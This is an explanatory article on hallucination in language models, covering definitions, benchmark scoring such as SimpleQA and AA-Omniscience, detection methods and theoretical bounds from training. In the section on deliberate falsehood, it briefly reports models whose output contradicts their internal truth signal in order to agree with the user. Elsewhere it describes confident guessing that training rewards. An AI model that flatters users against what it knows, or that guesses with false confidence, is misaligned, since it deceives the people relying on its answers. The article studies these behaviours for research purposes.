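# Hallucination in large language models: causes, measurement, and the comparison with cognitive overload

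## What counts as a hallucination

Large language models are programs that generate text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Researchers use the term hallucination for text these models sometimes generate that is fluent and confident but false. They also use it when a model claims that a document contains something it does not.

Even a very short question can produce a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, although the name does not fit the four letters. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".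 All three were wrong. The letters have at least one real meaning, the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT first said that the meaning depends on context, but still gave one. None of the assistants asked where the user had seen the letters, and none replied "I don't know", which researchers call an abstention.

### How a model produces an answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. For every token in its vocabulary it then computes a probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

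p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the upright bar means "given". In the DeepSeek answer, the model generated "Perfect" first, so every later token had to continue a name that began with "Perfect". "I don't know" is also a string of tokens with its own probability, and it competes with every possible expansion of the acronym. Nothing in this loop compares the finished sentence with a record of facts unless a developer has connected the model to a search engine or some other outside check.

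The model uses an operation called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. At each of its many layers, it gives every earlier token a numerical weight, then blends the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, and it has to fit the question, any attached documents and the answer so far.

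The probabilities come from training. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During pretraining, the first stage, the developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's short explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in this text aren't labeled true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern, so it can learn to produce something that looks like the expansion of an acronym without learning whether that expansion is correct.

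A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then collect human judgements of which answers are better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. These steps change the same parameters that pretraining set and do not add a separate store of checked facts.

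### Against the source, or against the world

"Hallucination" had a positive meaning when it entered computing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where engineers wanted programs to hallucinate, meaning to fill in detail missing from a blurred or damaged picture. It came to mean an error when captioning programs described objects that were not in the photograph. Researchers in machine translation used it for output that had little to do with the original sentence; *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how different fields use the term, quotes the early description "fluent but irrelevant". In all these cases the program had an input that a judge could compare with the output.

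The first standard division of hallucinations came from work on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems and asked trained annotators to mark every stretch that the article did not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article. For example, in summarizing an article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", combining a name and an office that both appeared in the article but were not connected there. An extrinsic hallucination adds something from outside the article, such as the name "Nigel Goldsmith" in another summary.

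Depending on the system, 73 to 79 per cent of summaries contained at least one hallucination, counting only words that all three annotators had marked. So did 77 per cent of the human-written sentences that BBC journalists had placed at the head of the same articles. The journalists had added background that was presumably true but not in the article, whereas over 90 per cent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. These systems are obsolete, so the rates don't apply to current assistants, but the distinction between "not in the source" and "not true" still does. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions, such as the year 2016, which one system correctly supplied for the mayoral election.

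Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. On their definition, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is anything the source can neither confirm nor refute. Most cases are classified the same way under both schemes, but some change. "Nigel" would become intrinsic because it contradicts an article about Zac. The description of Khan as a former mayor would arguably become extrinsic, because the article does not settle whether it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by the PGGB researchers, uses "extrinsic" in yet another sense, for output that contradicts the training data or external reality.

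None of this helps much with the PGGB question, which came with no source. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a different division for general-purpose assistants, between factuality and faithfulness errors, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it. A factuality error does not match the facts about the world, while a faithfulness error does not match a text that the model received. In the survey's example of a faithfulness error, a summary places the source of the Nile in "mountain ranges", although the passage in the prompt places it in the Great Lakes region. A fabrication is an invented answer about something that does not exist or is not in the supplied text. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

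The schemes can classify the same reply differently. Suppose a user asks for a summary of this passage: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it, and the architect Stephen Sauvestre designed the arches at its base." The passage has the wrong year, since the tower opened in 1889. Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Factual or faithfulness error |
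|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1899." | no hallucination | no hallucination | factual |
| "It opened in 1889." | extrinsic | intrinsic | faithfulness |
| "It stands in Paris." | extrinsic | extrinsic | faithfulness, on a strict reading |
| "Sauvestre's company built it." | intrinsic | intrinsic | both |

Only the reply about Sauvestre's company is wrong on every count. The reply with 1899 matches the passage but is false, while the one with 1889 is true but contradicts the passage. The remark about Paris is true and harmless, but many researchers would still call it a hallucination because nobody can verify it from the passage. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, goes further and counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. By that definition, a lucky guess at someone's birthday is a hallucination. One argument for this definition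 is that the next such guess will probably be wrong, but outsiders can rarely search the training data to check.

### Why the definition is still in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what to check an answer against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might mark it correct.

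Their proposal is that nobody should use the word without first stating a reference world W (whatever counts as true for the task), the part of W that the model could see, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. A function T then sorts each claim c in an answer y to a prompt x into true, false or unknown:

y is a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

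"1889" is false if the reference world is the Eiffel passage, and "1899" is false if it is the historical record. If the passage is the only reference, T returns "unknown" for the remark about Paris. The definition doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations, although both older definitions would have counted this one, so it unifies less than the paper's title suggests. Requiring a stated reference world still seems right, because a report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" (the paper's example) means little unless readers know what the answers were compared with.

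Stating the reference world leaves some difficulties unresolved. Kalai and colleagues, citing Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), note that a single response may contain several vague claims, and they avoid the problem by proving their results for an abstract set of errors. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) describes a computer-written basketball report that said Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and then that Isaiah Thomas scored 15, without mentioning that Thomas played for the other team. Reiter would call this a hallucination because it leads readers to believe something false, even though every word is literally true. He also asks whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close", and objects to counts that treat all errors alike. In a summary of a medical consultation, inventing a report that the patient was vomiting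 could change the treatment, while inventing one that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. A system that hallucinates more may therefore be the better one to use, if fewer of its hallucinations do damage.

Other names for hallucination include "confabulation" and "bullshit". *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) takes the first from psychology. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that the second is used by critics who think a model is indifferent to truth.

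### Errors that resemble hallucination

Some wrong answers are slips of reasoning. In an example from the survey by Huang and colleagues, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly subtracts 3 to get 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and writes x = 3, although the prompt contained everything it needed. The survey classifies this as a faithfulness error, under "logical inconsistency". The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues similarly treats miscounted letters as intrinsic hallucinations (asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials; there is one). It is safer to treat such slips separately when studying what causes hallucination. A longer calculation has more steps that can go wrong, but that alone doesn't explain why models invent funds and acronyms.

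Failing to find information in a document is different from making it up. Say a user attaches a long contract and asks for the notice period, which clause 14 sets at 60 days. If the model replies that the contract has no notice period, it has missed the clause, and the reply is wrong in roughly the way an unnecessary "I don't know" is wrong. If it replies "30 days", it has also made up a figure. A test that records only whether the model found the right figure will give both replies the same score.

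A model's facts can become outdated because its parameters stay fixed after training ends. It may, for example, name an office-holder who has since left. That answer is now a factual error, but it reproduces what was once correct, and a newer document in the prompt will often fix it. Huang and colleagues give a different kind of example under this heading. When asked who would be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, the model answered that Michelle Obama had entered the race, which was never true. The model fabricated this claim where its training data had a gap, rather than repeating outdated information.

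Deliberate falsehood is the hardest case to separate from hallucination. When a user asks for a short story or a sample lie, the false sentences are intended, and there is no need to call them hallucinations. But Huang and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity indicated whether a statement was true, while the output sometimes contradicted that signal to agree with the user. Liu and colleagues want to exclude such "incentive errors", including cases where training has pushed a model to sound certain when it is not. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, put rewarded guessing at the centre of their explanation of hallucination. A reader who sees only the answer cannot distinguish these cases, and the formula that Liu and colleagues propose does not distinguish them either, since it uses only the claims in the output. It is therefore more practical to define hallucination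 by the output and investigate the cause afterwards.

### The overload account

One popular explanation is that models hallucinate when a prompt demands more than some limited processing capacity. It borrows from cognitive load theory, a theory from educational psychology that uses the limits of working memory to explain why people make mistakes when they have to follow too many instructions at once or find one fact among many irrelevant ones. The overload account has some initial plausibility. The context window is finite, attention weights must add up to one, and Huang and colleagues, who do not speak of overload, list among the possible causes that attention "becomes diluted" as a text gets longer. If the account is right, errors should increase with the length of the prompt, the number of instructions, the amount of distracting text and the difficulty of the task. A test of this has to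 increase the demand while keeping the fact in question the same, since otherwise the harder prompts may also be about more obscure facts. Errors should also be rare when demand is low. This second prediction is easier to challenge, because the five-word question about the acronym PGGB demands about as little as a prompt can. A defender could answer that this is only one question, or adopt a weaker version in which overload is one of several causes, which would still predict that errors increase with demand but not that they are rare when demand is low.

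## How hallucination is measured, and current rates

The overload account is a claim about how often models go wrong, so testing it requires measuring their error rate. The measured hallucination rate depends on who or what judges the answers and on what researchers divide the number of errors by. For the same set of answers, the rate can be 21 per cent or 79 per cent depending only on the divisor.

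### Questions answered from memory

The simplest kind of test is a short question with one right answer and no document attached. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. One is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A human annotator wrote each question and supplied a reference answer with a link to a supporting page. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. The wording had to allow only one answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because "Chicago" and the name of their law firm are both right.

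SimpleQA's annotators also had to check four responses to each question from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and discard the question unless at least one response was incorrect. This keeps the test hard, but it also means a SimpleQA score doesn't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

A language model grades each answer by comparing it with the reference and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even when it is hedged, as when a reply names the right footballer, adds a wrong one and ends by admitting doubt. The first three columns below are results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, and the last two are calculated from them by division. The models are long out of date, but the figures show how the choice of divisor affects the rates.

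| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Incorrect, as a share of attempted questions | Incorrect, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 1% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 35% | 36% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 75% | 20% | 79% | 21% |

Claude 3 Haiku attempted only a quarter of the questions and got 79 per cent of those wrong. Counting the unanswered questions lowers its error rate to 21 per cent and makes it look far safer than GPT-4o, which answered seven times as many questions correctly. Both rates are accurate, but the 79 per cent figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to believe an answer Haiku has given.

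To check the grader, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades. They also had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Of the 56, 15 were correct answers that the grader had misjudged, and 28 resulted from faults in the questions, such as two reputable websites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Only 13 were the annotator's own mistakes, so about three-quarters of the apparent errors came from the grader or the questions. This hardly mattered for GPT-4o, which got most of the questions wrong, but for a model that gets nearly everything right, such faults could outnumber the real hallucinations.

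### Penalizing wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, extended this kind of test to professional knowledge in *AA-Omniscience*. Their original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy or ambiguous ones. The model has no search tool or documents, and is told to answer only if it is confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

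The grader, again a language model, uses four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers, then:

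accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are false, but it leaves correct answers out of the divisor, like the last column of the SimpleQA table. Suppose a model has 68 per cent accuracy and a 70 per cent hallucination rate. It failed to answer 32 of every 100 questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 70 per cent of those, so 0.70 × 32 = 22.4 per cent of all its responses are wrong. Its net score is 68 − 22.4 = 45.6. The table compares this model with three other imaginary models.

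| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, usually guesses | 68% | 70% | 22.4% | 45.6 |
| Knows less, rarely guesses | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 47.5 |
| Knows most, always guesses | 90% | 100% | 10% | 80 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The top two models are two points apart on net score, but one gives nine times as many wrong answers as the other. The third has a hallucination rate of 100%, the worst possible, but is wrong less than half as often as the first. The rates also cover different questions, because each model's rate is calculated only over the questions that model did not answer correctly.

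The net score is meant to combine knowledge and restraint by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of one point, so a wrong answer cancels a right one. Wei and colleagues had suggested that users set the penalty to suit their purpose, and gave nine points as an example. With a nine-point penalty, the model that usually guesses drops to 68 − 9 × 22.4 = −133.6, while the one that rarely guesses still has 27.5. A pharmacist and someone writing a pub quiz would reasonably pick different penalties, so no single formula suits both. Jackson and colleagues also point out that, with a one-point penalty, a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested.

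### The current leaderboard

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026. These were the top three results on each measure in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on 1 November 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (lowest first) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High): 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max): 68% | Gemini 4 Argon (High): 4% |
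| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max): 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh): 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High): 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max): 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh): 66% | Command A+: 14% |

The formulas give some of the figures missing from the lists. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 68 per cent accuracy and a net score of 46, so about 22 per cent of its responses must be wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 70 per cent, give or take a few points for rounding. This makes it close to the hypothetical model that usually guesses, and it has the most knowledge of any model on the leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon must have an accuracy of about 59 per cent, with wrong answers to about 5 per cent of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three for net score, so it can have answered at most about half the questions correctly.

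Scores from the original version and v1.1 aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis halved the set to 3,000 questions. It dropped the 600 it had previously published and those that had become too easy to show differences between models, then added new questions and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. Dropping easy questions can lower a model's net score without changing its hallucination rate. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20, has a net score of 40. If 30 of the questions it answered correctly are removed, it has 30 right and 20 wrong out of 70, and its net score falls to about 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50 per cent because the divisor excludes correct answers. The other revisions could raise or lower the rate.

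v1.1 also uses a different grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. Jackson and colleagues had chosen a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human graders. Changing the grader can by itself shift scores slightly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved checks to a newer grading model in August, most models' scores on its overall index, which combines several tests, shifted by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. A two-point gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one is more reliable.

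### Questions about a supplied text

These tests don't measure faithfulness errors, because they give the model no text to be faithful to. A faithfulness test supplies one or more documents with the question, and the judge has to compare the answer with them. Maynez and colleagues used three human annotators as judges. Most current tests use language models, and some of those models aren't given the documents.

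Artificial Analysis runs one such test, GDP.pdf, which the data company Surge AI designed. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, with 1,275 criteria for a good answer. For each criterion, the judge receives the task, the answer and that criterion, but never the PDF. In the earlier example of a contract with a 60-day notice period, the judge can check that the answer states 60 days if a criterion requires it. But if the answer also invents a fee for late notice, the judge cannot tell that the contract contains no such fee unless a criterion covers it.

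A legal test on the same site closes this gap. In Harvey LAB-AA, models draft legal documents for 120 private tasks, and three judges grade each draft. The current version also checks the drafts against the source documents, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero even if the draft meets every criterion. Someone still has to decide what is "material", which is the problem Reiter illustrated with the vomiting patient. A third test, MLCR-AA, has 60 questions about long medical records. An answer passes if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. Read literally, that rule excludes what Ji and colleagues call intrinsic hallucinations but allows invented details that the record doesn't mention.

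These tests measure the share of tasks a model passes. The failures include omissions as well as inventions, so a pass rate of 60 per cent does not imply a hallucination rate of 40 per cent. Such a test could therefore seem to confirm the overload account's claim that long documents cause hallucination, when they mainly cause omissions.

### Long answers, checked claim by claim

A biography or literature review can mix dozens of true and false claims, so a single grade for the whole answer is not very informative. Evaluators usually split the answer into separate claims, check each against a reference such as an encyclopedia or search results, and report the share that the reference supports. For example, the sentence "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, which opened in 1889 and is 400 metres tall" contains three claims, of which only the height is wrong (the tower is 330 metres tall).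 Grading the whole sentence would mark it false even though two of its three claims are true.

The gap between the share of claims that are false and the share of answers containing a false claim grows with answer length. If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a chance of 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, of containing at least one falsehood. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy for a system that makes an error in nearly half of such answers. The share of correct claims also overstates the reliability of a model that says very little, since an answer consisting of one obvious truth scores 100 per cent. Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors too, for instance when a claim about "he" is separated from the sentence that named him.

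Citations are the easiest claims to check, because a cited paper either exists or does not, but a language model used as the judge can still get them wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as citation checkers on a mix of real and fake references. Most of the models wrongly flagged far more real papers from 2024–2025 as fake than real papers from 2021–2023. They also caught more of the fakes among the recent references, but only because they were flagging nearly everything. Two models with later training data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, did not show the rise in false alarms. A model judging from memory probably mistakes papers it has never encountered for invented ones. An older model used to grade a newer one on recent facts may likewise count some of the newer model's knowledge as hallucination.

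### Detection without a reference answer

All these methods need a reference, which a user with a new question doesn't have. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the model's own behaviour, such as inconsistent answers. Wei and colleagues asked models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times each at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is). For every model, the more often its most common answer came up, the more likely that answer was to be right.

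Semantic entropy, a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, turns this into a score. A program collects several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. In the simplest version it then computes

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If they split five, three and two, H is about 1.03, and if all ten differ it is about 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. The method can't catch a model that gives the same false answer every time, since H is then 0 as well.

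*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared semantic entropy and several other detectors with a cruder signal, the length of the answer. It tested them on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three sets of short questions. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, semantic entropy scored 0.77 on Llama and 0.73 on Mistral. The average length of ten answers did nearly as well, scoring 0.72 and 0.71, because wrong answers tended to be longer. On Mistral, length did better than Eigenscore, a detector that analyses the model's internal activity.

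The study counted refusals as hallucinations, although AA-Omniscience is designed to encourage abstention. When the right answer is a name or a date, a polite refusal is longer than a correct reply, so some of length's apparent predictive power may come from detecting refusals. The result also concerns short questions, so it does not show that a long biography is less reliable than a short one.

The paper also found a flaw in the labels that earlier studies had used. Many had judged answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference. A common rule treats any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. Against the reference "Michio Sugeno", the correct sentence "The IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award for 2010 was given to Michio Sugeno" scores 0.29 and fails, while the wrong answer "Michio Kaku" scores 0.5 and passes. Because the rule penalizes length,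 detectors that respond to length look good under it. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE with a language-model judge, the AUROC of one detector on Mistral fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

The replacement judge was better but far from perfect. On 200 answers that three people had also graded, it caught 96 per cent of the errors, but the human graders accepted about a quarter of the answers it marked as wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

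### Rates over time

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. A year later, the best was 54. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so they aren't exactly comparable. But Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original, so the new questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

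Models have improved in different ways. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 26 per cent, but Jackson and colleagues put its accuracy at only 16 per cent, so it was wrong more often than right. Gemini 4 Carbon now combines a lower rate with much greater knowledge. The most accurate models of 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39 per cent of questions correctly and had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 per cent correctly on a harder set of questions, and gives far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 did, mainly because of its greater knowledge. Its hallucination rate is still around 70 per cent because it usually guesses when it lacks the answer.

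Invented references have declined more clearly. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which retested 50 published findings on 20 models. They report that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations, "though some models still do". They class the original finding as expired, meaning that the fitted effect has shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size, so a fall from 55 to 11 per cent would qualify. They rate hallucinations about niche subjects and invented software package names as weakened but not expired. The analysis is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed, as UA.News notes in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic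 references*, which relays a report by *Nature*.

Fake references in the scientific literature have become more common. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz, of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) also covered preprints and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, while the *Lancet* team had flagged only 4,046 in just over three years. The extra preprints don't obviously explain such a large gap, and the two studies may well have used very different standards for deciding that a reference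 does not exist.

Both trends can be real. The retest measures how often a new model invents a reference when someone asks it for a literature review, while the audits count the invented references that end up in print. That count also depends on how many authors use a model, which model they use, and whether they check its output. Published papers also lag behind the newest models, because biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. The *Lancet* audit stopped in February 2026, so most of the papers in its final weeks were written by the autumn of 2025, before any of the models that now rarely invent references existed.

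## Why training on text produces false statements

A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text, such as a popular misconception. But Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. They prove that a model that does badly at the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones will also generate false statements, unless its probabilities depart from those of the training text.

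### From classifying statements to generating them

Picture a test that mixes two kinds of statement in equal parts: true ones from the same source as the training text, and false ones that the tester picks at random. Any language model can act as a classifier here, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The tester sets a threshold, accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above the threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 of Kalai and colleagues links the classifier's mistakes to the model's own output:

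err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones; |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies when the threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is the gap |q(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements whose model probability is above the threshold. The model generates a statement from A with probability q(A), and the training source does so with probability p(A).

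Suppose every possible statement assigns one of 365 birthdays to one of 1,000 people, so 1,000 statements are true and 364,000 are false. The training source and the model both mention everyone equally often. The model always gives the correct date for 800 people, whose birthdays it has learned, and picks a random date for the other 200. Each statement about one of those 200 people therefore has a probability of 1/365,000 under the model, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, and the classifier rejects it. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the 200 true ones. They make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 10 per cent. Both the model and the source produce the 800 known birthdays 80 per cent of the time, so δ is zero. The bound is 20 − 0.3 = 19.7 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9 per cent.

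The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. A false statement that the classifier wrongly accepts has a model probability above 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The true statements that the classifier wrongly rejects all lie below the threshold. If δ is small, the model must generate below-threshold statements about as often as the source does. True statements can make up very little of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

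The theorem holds for any program that assigns probabilities to text. It does not depend on attention, the context window or even next-word prediction, so explaining these errors does not require assuming an overloaded processor.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does one that recites only the 800 birthdays it has learned. Both are consistent with Theorem 1 because their δ is large. The reciting model produces known birthdays 100 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in the source, so δ is 20 per cent and the bound falls below zero.

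A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often things turn out to be true. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting. When a fully calibrated forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 30 per cent of such days, and the same holds for every other percentage. A small δ requires the match at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every string the same probability would meet this requirement.

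Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log q(x) over statements x from the training source. This loss is high when the model gives a low probability to statements the source produces. If all the model's above-threshold probabilities are multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), which is δ apart from its sign. If a model put 95 per cent of its probability on the 800 birthdays it knew, the slope would be 0.15, and training could reduce the loss by shifting some probability to the people whose birthdays it did not know, which produces the false dates.

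This argument concerns the loss over the whole source, but developers have only a finite sample of it, and a model that trains on the same sample many times can lower its loss by memorizing the sample. Some direct evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated in practice. Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a type of post-training. The chart covers four-option multiple-choice questions, a much easier case than open-ended text.

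### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 does not predict which facts a model will get wrong, so Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help anyone work out another person's. If an answer was missing from the training data, the model's output cannot depend on it, so no classifier can beat a coin toss on average. The model's misclassification rate is therefore about half the probability of meeting an unseen fact, and multiplying by the factor of two in Theorem 1 gives the full probability.

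The remaining problem is to estimate how much is unseen. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how much the training text has left out. The resulting theorem holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

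err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" denotes the smallest such number across all questions.

If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate for birthdays is below the 20 per cent given in popular accounts, because the proof subtracts correction terms. With N = 100 million, these are 2/364 = 0.5 per cent and 145.5/10,000 = 1.5 per cent, so the bound is about 18 per cent minus δ. With N = 10,000, the sampling term alone is 90 per cent, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. At a singleton rate of 20 per cent, N has to reach roughly 330,000 before the bound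 rises above zero, even with perfect calibration. The bound is weak for small N because the proof is conservative, so it does not show that models with less training data are safer. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate, for N = 100 million, would be at most about 20.1 per cent. For large N, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

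The 20 per cent is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different obscure person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20 per cent, although 20 of the 21 facts appear only once. The error rate applies when users ask about Einstein as often as the training text mentions him. Someone who asks only about people whose birthdays are missing from the text will get a wrong date almost every time the model answers.

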